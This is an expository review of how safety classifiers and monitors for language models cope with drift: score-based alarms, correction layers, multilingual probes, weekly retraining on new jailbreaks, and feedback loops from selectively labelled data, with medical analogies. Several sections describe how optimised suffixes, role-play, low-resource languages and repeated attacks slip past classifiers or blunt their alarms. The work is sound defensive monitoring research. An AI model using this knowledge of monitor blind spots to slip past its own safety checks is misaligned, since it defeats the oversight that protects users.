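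## Safety classifiers when users, languages and attacks change

After a model update, an owner can score stored prompts again to see what changed. That doesn't work when the traffic changes but the model doesn't, because the stored prompts get the same scores as before. The owner has to look at live traffic instead, most of which is unlabeled.

### Alarms on unlabelled scores

A simple alarm compares recent scores with reference scores from normal traffic. Leong tested one on four safety classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026). It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of recent scores below the cut-off and the share of reference scores below it. If 90% of reference scores but only 60% of recent ones are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.3. Leong calculated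 it over the latest 100 or 200 scores and set the alarm level using 50 streams of benign prompts.

Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. All 800 streams eventually set off the alarm. Leong counted a detection only if the first alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off no alarm. 694 streams (86.8%) met both conditions, and the other 106 failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. The average delay was 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one.

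| Average delay in prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Mixed-language prompts | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Long prompts | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Public jailbreaks | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Optimised attack suffixes | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

The alarm's delay depends on both the classifier and the kind of change. Llama Guard's alarm took more than three times as long for mixed-language prompts as for attack suffixes (strings of tokens that an algorithm picks to fool a classifier), while DeBERTa's took slightly less time for mixed-language prompts than for suffixes. An owner who has tested an alarm on one kind of change therefore can't assume it will be as quick on another.

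An alarm shows that scores have changed, not necessarily that accuracy has fallen. Leong's new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were benign, so the alarm may have responded to a prevalence shift, which leaves the operating point unchanged. The long prompts are a clearer example. Leong's software cut every text off at 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 long prompts contained only harmless text when the classifiers scored them, yet the alarm still went off within 25 to 47 prompts on average.

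The alarm can also fail to go off when accuracy falls. Leong tested it on 22 suffix attacks that had made DeBERTa score harmful prompts as safe. Successful attacks have scores like those of benign prompts, and the alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

Ordinary variety among benign users can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed benign prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

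In the main test, all the traffic changed at once, which made the change easy to spot. In a simulation where only some prompts were new, the sliding window reached an 80% detection rate only when new prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same rate when they made up 4%, after about 930 prompts. But Leong's two runs of the CUSUM test on mixed benign traffic gave false-alarm rates of nearly 100% and 6.6%, for unknown reasons.

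### Adapting without labels after an alarm

Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers without new labels, using conformal prediction. This method returns a set of possible verdicts that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and it abstains if the set contains both verdicts or neither. After an alarm, Leong's version reweights old labelled prompts to match the new traffic, as Afrin and Shihab did. A second classifier sets the weights by comparing the embeddings of old and new prompts, which are the numbers that represent each text inside the safety classifier.

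The second classifier separated old prompts from new ones almost perfectly for three of the four safety classifiers, as also happened in Afrin and Shihab's work when the task changed. Nearly every old prompt then got the same minimum weight, and the owner got no warning that the reweighting had failed. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the right verdict fell from 89% to about 18%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%.

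Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made the two groups harder to separate. On public jailbreaks, this raised the share of correct sets from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure the effect on other changes, or how often the system abstained by returning both verdicts. Abstaining more often would also raise the share of correct sets.

### Repairing a correction layer before the classifier

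Regime-Conditional Verification, the method by Sandoval and Topcu that adds a small correction layer to an unchanged classifier, uses an alarm to decide when to collect labels. Its full cycle has five steps:

1. **Correct verdicts.** One linear probe handles the classifier's "safe" verdicts and another handles its "unsafe" ones. Each takes the classifier's internal state as input and estimates the probability that the verdict is wrong under the owner's policy. The system reverses the verdict if that probability exceeds 50%.
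2. **Watch for drift.** For each kind of verdict, a CUSUM test tracks how often the estimated chance of being correct is low. It raises an alarm if this happens persistently more often than in normal traffic.
3. **Label a sample.** After an alarm, the owner labels 300 fresh cases and refits the probes and their calibration.
4. **Test the update.** The owner tries the new probes on 300 other labelled cases. They pass if the true-positive rate is no more than 5 points below its level before the drift and the false-positive rate no more than 5 points above.
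5. **Try again or fine-tune.** If the update fails, the owner labels another 300 cases, up to a total of 1,200. If no update passes, the owner fine-tunes the classifier and refits the probes.

The two verdicts need separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared probe did.

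Unlike recalibration, this repair can treat two cases with the same score differently. Sandoval and Topcu also tried probes that used only the classifier's score. In every comparison, the full probes caught more of the unsafe content the classifier had missed than these did, by 9 to 49 percentage points. Many of the missed cases had confident "safe" scores, so moving the threshold far enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless cases.

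The correction layer can even handle some policy changes, which are concept shifts. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had no training on this rule, and on one dataset their detection rate was about 12 points lower for violations of it than for violations of familiar rules. With labels that reflected the new rule, the correction layer cut the gap to less than 2 points.

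To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu held ten categories of harm out of the probes' training and introduced them one at a time into traffic that Llama Guard 3 was checking. After 2,000 normal cases, the new category's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 cases. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the share reached 11.5%, about 7,300 cases into the attack. Roughly 420 of those cases were from the new category. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 streams with no attack. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm on the classifier's ordinary scores detected all 100 attacks slightly later, at a share of 13.4%, with no false alarms in the 90 normal streams. Since this simpler alarm works about as well, the main advantage of the correction layer is in the repair.

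The repair experiment covered 100 drift episodes, ten for each category. Updated probes passed the test within the label budget in 79 episodes, 64 of them after the first 300 labels. The median number of labels used was 600, including the cases used for testing. When the owner could label every suitable case in the dataset, between 1,817 and 3,720 per episode, updated probes passed in 87 episodes.

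These figures probably overstate how much the repairs improved detection. The update raised the true-positive rate in only 44 of the 79 repaired episodes, and the median change over all 79 was 1.4 points. In the other 35, the old probes would probably have met the detection standard too. Some updates could also pass or fail by chance, because with 300 cases the true-positive rate has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance.

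Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier in only one of the remaining episodes, so the results don't show how often this last resort works. In that episode, which involved disinformation, 3,720 labels had brought no lasting gain in detection. Fine-tuning on 480 cases raised the classifier's own true-positive rate by an average of 6.3 points across five training runs, but four of the five resulting versions blocked too many harmless cases. After Sandoval and Topcu refitted the correction layer on 300 fresh labels, all five versions met the original standard on a large test set. Four also passed a new 300-case test, and the fifth missed by one unsafe case.

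Repeated attacks can weaken the alarm, because after each repair the owner resets it to treat the current mix of traffic, including attacks, as normal. In five sequences of attacks, the system made 12 repairs in total. Three sequences ended when a repair failed, and two ended when a new attack did not set off the alarm because the reference traffic already contained so many earlier attacks. Without an alarm, the owner would not have labelled any cases and could not have known whether the new attack was getting through.

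### New languages and writing styles

A new language can shift a probe's scores without destroying its ranking of prompts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three language models on harmful prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 44% in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Burmese. The researchers calculated the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts in ten widely used languages. They then used this difference as a direction along which to score prompts in every language, as a linear probe would.

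The original direction had an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model usually answered harmful requests. But harmful prompts in the low-resource languages scored lower on average, so a threshold chosen on the ten original languages could miss them. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold. Estimating a new direction from the same examples usually worked less well than keeping the old one and changing the threshold.

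Aziz and colleagues chose thresholds that gave the best F1 on nearly balanced data. This is much easier than meeting a false-positive rate of 1%, which requires hundreds of benign prompts in the new language. The old weights also worked less well on some models. When the researchers added labels from one low-resource language to a classifier for Gemma, its average F1 was 0.91 both in that language and in the other low-resource languages. For Llama, the average F1 was 0.80 in the language the labels came from and 0.63 in the others.

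Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly show a similar pattern, though they don't detect harm. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 maths problems from English into nine languages. The share solved by Qwen3-4B, a small model, ranged from 72% in English to 15% in Swahili. The next table gives averages over the nine non-English languages. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates.

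| Probe for Qwen3-4B | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| Trained on English, then recalibrated on all ten languages | 0.729 | 0.099 |
| Trained on all ten languages, with the same number of labels | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| Trained on the language being tested | 0.758 | 0.031 |

The English probe kept most of its ranking ability, but its calibration error was four times that of probes trained on each language. Recalibration removed only about a fifth of this error, probably because it applied one curve to languages that needed separate corrections. Paganelli and colleagues also used such probes to choose one of eight model configurations to solve each problem. Recalibrating the English probes closed 26% of the gap between them and probes trained on all ten languages (95% interval: 10% to 39%).

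Changes in writing style also hurt ranking less than some other changes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes trained on textbook-style medical statements had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new statements in the same style.

| Change | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Patient language, clinical notes or slang | 0.10 |
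| Questions from MMLU-medical, another exam collection | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

Calibration error averaged 0.341 across styles. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.135, but isotonic regression lowered it only to 0.234, probably because only about 100 labelled statements were available for fitting. Training on all four writing styles raised AUROC on the three previously unfamiliar ones by an average of 0.06, so it also recovered some of the lost ranking performance.

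Recalibration would help little on MedMCQA, where the probes' AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting those questions in the style of the training questions made no difference. The probes may partly depend on how the exam authors write wrong answers.

### Regular retraining on new jailbreaks

Attackers keep changing their prompts, which is the main argument for retraining on a schedule. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts and a few of the jailbreaks came from real chatbot conversations. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on them, and the team used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day.

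The detector was a language model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned on the first month of data. Without further training, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The team then retrained it every week on all the data so far, using either human labels or the detector's own classifications as labels.

| True-positive rate | Never retrained | Weekly, human labels | Weekly, own labels |
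|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 0.1% false positives | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Whole model, 1% false positives | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Last layer only, 1% false positives | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the old detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Each row compares detectors at the same false-positive rate, so the gain can't come from moving the threshold. With human labels, retraining only the last layer worked as well as retraining the whole model, so the frozen layers still contained enough information to recognise the new jailbreaks. Similarly, updated language models usually still contain the signal that an old probe can no longer detect.

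Training the detector on its own verdicts (self-training) worked only under favourable conditions. Starting from only one week of human-labelled data, weekly self-training detected 97.3% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false positive rate, compared with 99.8% for retraining on human labels. Monthly self-training detected 95.6%, about the same as no retraining. Self-training only the last layer made the detector slightly worse than no retraining.

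The benchmark probably makes retraining look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combined 76 templates with different harmful requests, so a retrained detector was often tested on templates that were already in its training data. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. When they tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of automatically generated attack that were not in the data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14%, respectively, of the prompts that had produced harmful replies.

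A separate check for new kinds of attack did better. If a reply looks harmful, this check replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and counts how many types of harm appear in the replies. It can therefore detect a jailbreak that works for many requests, whatever its wording. The check caught 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of successful GCG prompts. Its false-positive rate was about 1% on the main dataset, so the team suggests using it to find new attacks for people to review.

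### Retraining tests from 2026

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of retraining a commercial safety classifier made by the security company Sangfor, where some of the researchers work. Each round responded to threats that had got past the classifier. In each round, staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts, and the system trains a new classifier on a selection of these plus the data from earlier rounds. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process.

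| Threat | Classifier | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| | Retrained | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| | Retrained | 97.7% | 1.7% |

For both role-play and gambling, new thresholds would have been a poor substitute for retraining. The original classifier caught nearly every role-play attack but blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play. Ming and colleagues don't report AUROC, but we can roughly estimate the effect of a new threshold by assuming that scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal spread. On that assumption, raising the threshold until the false-positive rate for role-play fell to 1.7% would have cut detection to about 27%. For gambling, a threshold with a 1.5% false-positive rate would have caught only about 8% of harmful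 requests.

Retraining on one threat did not prepare the classifier well for the next. On harmful requests disguised in mathematical notation, F1 was 0.58 at the start and only 0.69 after five rounds of retraining on other threats. It rose to 0.97 once the training data included that disguise. The classifier kept its general ability, and none of its scores on six public benchmarks fell by more than 0.003 between the first and last versions. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further human help. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, for which the language models could not write good training data.

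The gain from retraining depends on how much the traffic has changed. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to update a classifier of toxic comments, concentrating on examples the classifier was likely to get wrong. The true-positive rate rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the dataset the classifier had trained on, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a different dataset built to expose weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. The paper also found that a general test for changes in language missed some changes in harmful content that narrower checks caught, such as a rise in attacks on people's identity. One of the narrower checks counts missed toxic comments, so it needs labels or a substitute for them.

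Developers can respond to drift without retraining the classifier. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a classifier that follows a written list of what users may ask an AI agent to do, and its developers usually revise the list instead of the classifier's weights. Signs of drift prompt an investigation but never change the active list automatically. The developers use one set of examples to propose changes and another to test them. They keep all variants of an attack in the same set, so a revised list can't pass the test just because it covers an attack they had already seen in another form.

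## Updating on data that the monitor has influenced

A working monitor changes the data its owner later uses to update it. Staff treat patients after a sepsis alert, and some of those patients never develop sepsis. When a company blocks a flagged request, nobody sees how the language model would have responded. Reviewers mostly label the cases that the monitor flagged. Recalibrating or retraining on such data can make a good monitor worse.

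### When a successful alert looks like overprediction

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

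Suppose a model of this kind scores 10,000 patients and alerts the doctor when the predicted risk reaches 30%. Its predictions are exactly right for patients whose doctors get no alert. Treatment after an alert prevents half of the cases.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Cases without the alert | Cases with the alert | Observed rate with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged | 40% | 400 | 200 | 20% |
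| 9,000 not flagged | 2% | 180 | 180 | 2% |
| All 10,000 | 5.8% | 580 | 380 | 3.8% |

The model now seems to predict about 50% too many cases. Its AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.72, although it ranks patients by their untreated risk as well as before. A new intercept fitted to these outcomes lowers the 40% prediction to 28%, and a new intercept and slope lower it to 20%. Both predictions are below the alert threshold, so the alerts stop. Among the next 10,000 patients, 200 develop a condition that treatment would have prevented.

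Those patients' outcomes then make the recalibrated model's predictions look too low. Recalibrating again on the latest data restores the original predictions and the alerts, and the cycle starts over. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists this kind of oscillation among the risks of retraining a model that influences its own data.

The 20% figure correctly estimates the risk for patients who get an alert and treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs the 40% figure. The same counts would appear if hospitals had started treating these patients well without the alert, and then 20% would be the right prediction. The owner can't tell from outcomes alone which of these happened.

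The opposite error is harder to notice. In an example from Balcarcel et al., a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO. More of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. The predictions match the outcomes, so a calibration check shows no problem even if ECMO would have saved some of these patients.

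### Cases that nobody labels

When an AI company blocks a request, the outcome is missing rather than altered. This matters when the label depends on the outcome. A reviewer can still decide whether a blocked prompt broke the policy, but Gao's probe predicted whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions, and no one can observe that if the agent is stopped first.

Statisticians say data has selective labels when the decision being studied also determines which cases are labeled. The monitor from earlier examples has a true-positive rate of 37% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so in 100,000 cases that include 1,000 attacks, it flags 370 attacks and 990 harmless cases. If reviewers label only the flagged cases, they know about only the attacks the monitor caught, so its measured true-positive rate is 100%.

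Refitting on only the flagged cases gives the new monitor no examples of the 630 attacks that the old one missed. Adding the unflagged cases to the training data as harmless is worse, because it mislabels those 630 attacks, which are 63% of the total.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Ensign and colleagues on the same problem in policing, where a model sends officers to areas in proportion to the crimes discovered there. If the model learns only from those discoveries, it eventually sends every officer to one area, even if crime rates differ only slightly between areas. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes a similar loop for diseases that doctors recognise more readily in some patients than in others. Research on diagnosed cases reinforces the habits that left the other cases undiagnosed.

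### Simulations of retraining

Adam's team simulated self-fulfilling predictions using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the team changed the recorded outcome to death, as if doctors had trusted the prediction and given only palliative care. They then updated the model on the altered records and tested it on separate, unaltered ones.

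In one test, they trained a logistic regression on 10% of the data, updated it in batches on 70% and tested it on the rest. The AUROC stayed stable over about 50 updates while the false-positive rate kept rising. They reset the threshold after each update to hold that rate at 20%, but this didn't work because they chose the threshold using the altered records. Patients the model had wrongly flagged now counted as deaths, so the measured false-positive rate was too low, and raising it to 20% pushed the true rate above 20%.

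Without this feedback, a random forest updated every year did much better than one that was never updated, but with feedback it did worse. Refitting on only the past year's data, which earlier researchers had recommended after a hospital changed its record system, was among the worst strategies. Refitting on all the data, including the original training set, slowed the damage because most of those labels were still correct.

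Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated alerts that prevent the predicted outcome in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. To test retraining, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death and applied it to the next. They changed a fixed share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, then retrained and recalibrated the model. They always set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

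When the alerts prevented only 5% of correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised the false-positive rate from 56% to 73%. Averaged over all rounds, the false-positive rate was 40% with no prevention, 52% when alerts prevented 5% of these deaths and 59% when they prevented 50%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. According to HealthDay (2023), specificity fell by 9% to 39% after retraining in the journal version of the study.

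Some of the loss may come from deaths that the simulation added. It changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths, to represent staff neglecting some patients with low scores. If 10% of patients die, the first round of the 5% scenario changes about 4.5 deaths to survivals and about 4 survivals to deaths per 1,000 patients. Deaths among patients who looked healthy make it especially hard to catch 90% of deaths without many false alarms.

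One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney-injury alert that prevented some later deaths, then trained a new model to predict death. When the alert was effective for half of the correctly flagged patients, it prevented 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its false-positive rate rose from 37% to 46%. An AI company could face the same problem if a prompt filter blocks the attacks that a reply monitor would have learned from.

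Both studies are simulations, and Adam's team calls theirs a worst-case analysis. The false-positive rate rose more slowly when simulated clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement. The size of the effect at a real hospital depends on how often an alert changes what staff do, and many hospitals don't record this.

### Obtaining usable labels

The simplest remedy for selective labels is a random audit of unflagged cases. In the example, 98,640 cases went unflagged and 630 of them were attacks, so labelling a random 1,000 would find about six. That count would be consistent with anywhere from about 220 to 1,300 missed attacks. An audit of 10,000 cases would narrow the error in that estimate to about 25% either way, but would require ten times as much labelling. The owner can again sample more heavily from higher-scoring cases, but every unflagged case needs some chance of selection.

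As with the earlier sampling by score, the owner weights each labelled case by one divided by its chance of being labelled, which gives a weight of 1 for a flagged case and about 99 for an audited one. With these weights, the 370 flagged attacks and roughly six audited ones represent about 1,000 attacks, which is the correct total. The estimate is unstable, however, because one extra attack in the audit adds 99 to it.

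Audits and weights can't recover an outcome that treatment has changed. The owner could in principle weight untreated patients by their chance of going untreated, unless a threshold alone decides who gets the intervention. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that such a threshold leaves no untreated patients above it to weight. The paper suggests pausing the intervention for a time or using the control group of a randomised trial. It also proposes a way to add data from treated patients without the bias of simply pooling the two groups.

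A holdout group continuously provides outcomes for untreated patients. Suppose the hospital in the first example randomly withholds the alert for 10% of patients. This group includes 100 high-risk patients, about 40 of whom develop the condition. The hospital learns that the untreated risk is about 40%, give or take 10 percentage points, but around 20 of those 40 patients would have stayed well with an alert. Adam and colleagues add that doctors may stop trusting a system that treats two similar patients differently. Randomising whole wards or hospitals avoids this problem, but Balcarcel's team warns that such trials are expensive, can be unethical and may take so long that the model is out of date when they end.

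Changes to the threshold can provide some of the same information without withholding alerts at random. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) compares patients just above and just below the threshold. If a hospital raises its threshold from 10% to 15%, patients with a 12% risk get treatment before the change but not after it. The method assumes that staff don't adjust a patient's inputs to get a particular result. It gives good information about patients with risks near the threshold, but little about a patient with a 60% risk.

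Unlike hospitals, owners of AI monitors can run a blocked request in an isolated system and label the result without ever sending it to the user. This takes computing time, and an agent may behave differently in a simulated environment.

Another remedy is to choose an outcome that the intervention can't change. Vaid's team separates diagnostic models, which estimate a patient's condition when the data was collected, from prognostic models, which predict what will happen later. Treatment can't change whether the patient already had the condition when the data was collected. Similarly, blocking doesn't change a label for the prompt itself. But an alert can affect who gets tested, and the monitor's owner may care less about such an outcome than about the one the monitor was built to prevent.

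An owner who isn't sure whether the monitor affects outcomes at all can find out with an experiment. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a test that intervenes on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. The owner would have to repeat the test, because how much staff rely on the monitor may change over time.

Excluding affected cases from retraining is easier, but the evidence for it is mixed. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, dropping every case that the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the incorrect labels. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, dropping patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction did not fully restore performance. Excluding cases also removes many of the positive ones, which are already scarce. When models were given an input that recorded whether staff had acted on a prediction, they relied on it too heavily. Both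 approaches require the hospital to record when staff act on an alert, and Vaid's team recommends starting these records immediately.

### The risks of updating repeatedly

Even with sound labels, each update can fit random variation, as the quarterly refits of the lung-transplant model did. Retraining more often may also bring no benefit. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency visits. The average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with quarterly retraining.

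Retraining can also make a monitor worse at detecting older attacks. If an attack disappears from traffic for a year and the owner retrains only on recent cases, the new monitor may miss the attack when it returns. Keeping old examples in the training data, as Sangfor's system does, reduces this risk but slows adaptation if the old labels no longer apply. For neural networks, Adam's team suggests elastic weight consolidation, a method that limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data.

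A separate problem is that reusing test data to choose among updates exaggerates the chosen update's detection rate. Suppose an owner tries 20 updates on the same 100 attacks, and each has a true detection rate of 37%. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 46% by luck. Similar monitors make similar errors, so the usual exaggeration is smaller, but it grows with each candidate the owner tries. Sandoval and Topcu used fresh cases for every acceptance test, which avoids the problem but requires more labels.

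Jenkins and colleagues propose prequential testing for models that update continually. The current version predicts each new case before its outcome is known, and the owner records the error before adding the case to the training data. Since each version may exist for only one case, the recorded errors measure how well the updating procedure performs over time. Prequential testing doesn't remove the monitor's influence on the outcomes.

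That influence also makes it hard to predict where repeated retraining will lead. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulated a model that directs extra support to students it predicts will fail, with 2,000 new labelled students after each deployment. A 95% confidence region from one retraining contained that round's ideal model close to 95% of the time, but it contained the stable model, which further retraining would not change, much less often.

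### Bayesian updating with a performance guarantee

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, BLR, for limiting the harm from frequent updates. BLR puts a logistic regression on top of an existing model. For recalibration, the regression's only input is the existing model's score. It can also take either a few patient variables or the score of a second model that the owner keeps refitting.

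BLR starts with a prior distribution, which describes which coefficients are plausible before any new data arrive. The prior is centred on the original model's calibration, and a narrower prior makes BLR slower to move away from it. After each outcome, BLR updates the distribution using Bayes' rule. A variant, MarBLR, assumes that the right coefficients may change from time to time, so it gives older cases less influence.

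The team measures error with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Type I regret is the average increase in log loss from updating compared with leaving the original model alone. Type II regret is the average excess over the best revisions that someone could have chosen in hindsight. Updating more aggressively tends to raise the first and lower the second. For BLR with d coefficients and T cases, the limit on Type I regret is proportional to

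(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d)

The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including one that an adversary chooses. With 10,000 cases, the expression equals 0.0017 for two coefficients and 0.51 for the 4,096 weights of a typical probe. If 1% of cases are attacks, giving every case a score of 1% has a log loss of 0.056. The guarantee is therefore useful for recalibrating a probe's score, but it is too loose to be useful for refitting all the weights, because 0.51 is far larger than that loss.

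The team tested the methods on 108,002 hospital admissions between 2012 and 2020, using a model that predicted diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). In the table, a calibration index of 0 means perfect calibration.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never updated | 0.904 | 1.53 |
| BLR recalibration | 0.906 | 0.69 |
| MarBLR recalibration | 0.907 | 0.45 |
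| Regular refitting alone | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| BLR combining the original and refitted models | 0.924 | 0.43 |

Recalibration removed more than half of the calibration error. Refitting improved the ranking, and BLR then improved the refitted model's calibration. In a simulation where the refitted model suddenly became unreliable, BLR's performance dropped before it shifted weight back to the original model.

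That temporary drop is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only average log loss over the whole period. An updated model can be worse than the original for a while. It can also be worse for one group of patients throughout, unless the owner runs a separate copy of BLR for each group. The guarantee also doesn't cover the true-positive rate at a threshold.

Feng's team assumes that the owner can measure the true outcomes without bias. In the successful-alert example, BLR would learn to predict 20% for the high-risk patients because that matches the recorded outcomes. Its log loss on those records would be lower than the original model's, so the guarantee would hold even though the alerts would stop. The team suggests withholding predictions from some patients at random, or using causal methods to estimate what would have happened without the predictions, and says both need more research.

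### Approving kinds of update in advance

Medical regulation adds another constraint, because a change to an approved device can require a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers make changes without a new application if they described them beforehand in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects.

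The FDA's December 2024 version divides the methods into four parts: managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates. A plan for a sepsis alert might allow a new intercept after a small local test and a refit after a larger one. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains which modifications still require a new submission. The recommendations aren't binding, and manufacturers may meet the legal requirements in other ways.

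*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, in draft since January 2025, is a priority for completion in fiscal 2027. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes new guidance from an international forum of regulators that aims to make the rules for such plans more consistent between countries.

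An update plan approved in advance can still cause harm if its procedure is flawed. For example, a plan might tell a hospital to recalibrate whenever observed cases fall below 80% of those predicted. In the example of the successful alert, the ratio is 66%, so following the plan would switch off an alert that was preventing 200 cases. A safer plan would also require outcomes from a holdout group, or another estimate of untreated risk, before anyone lowers the predictions.
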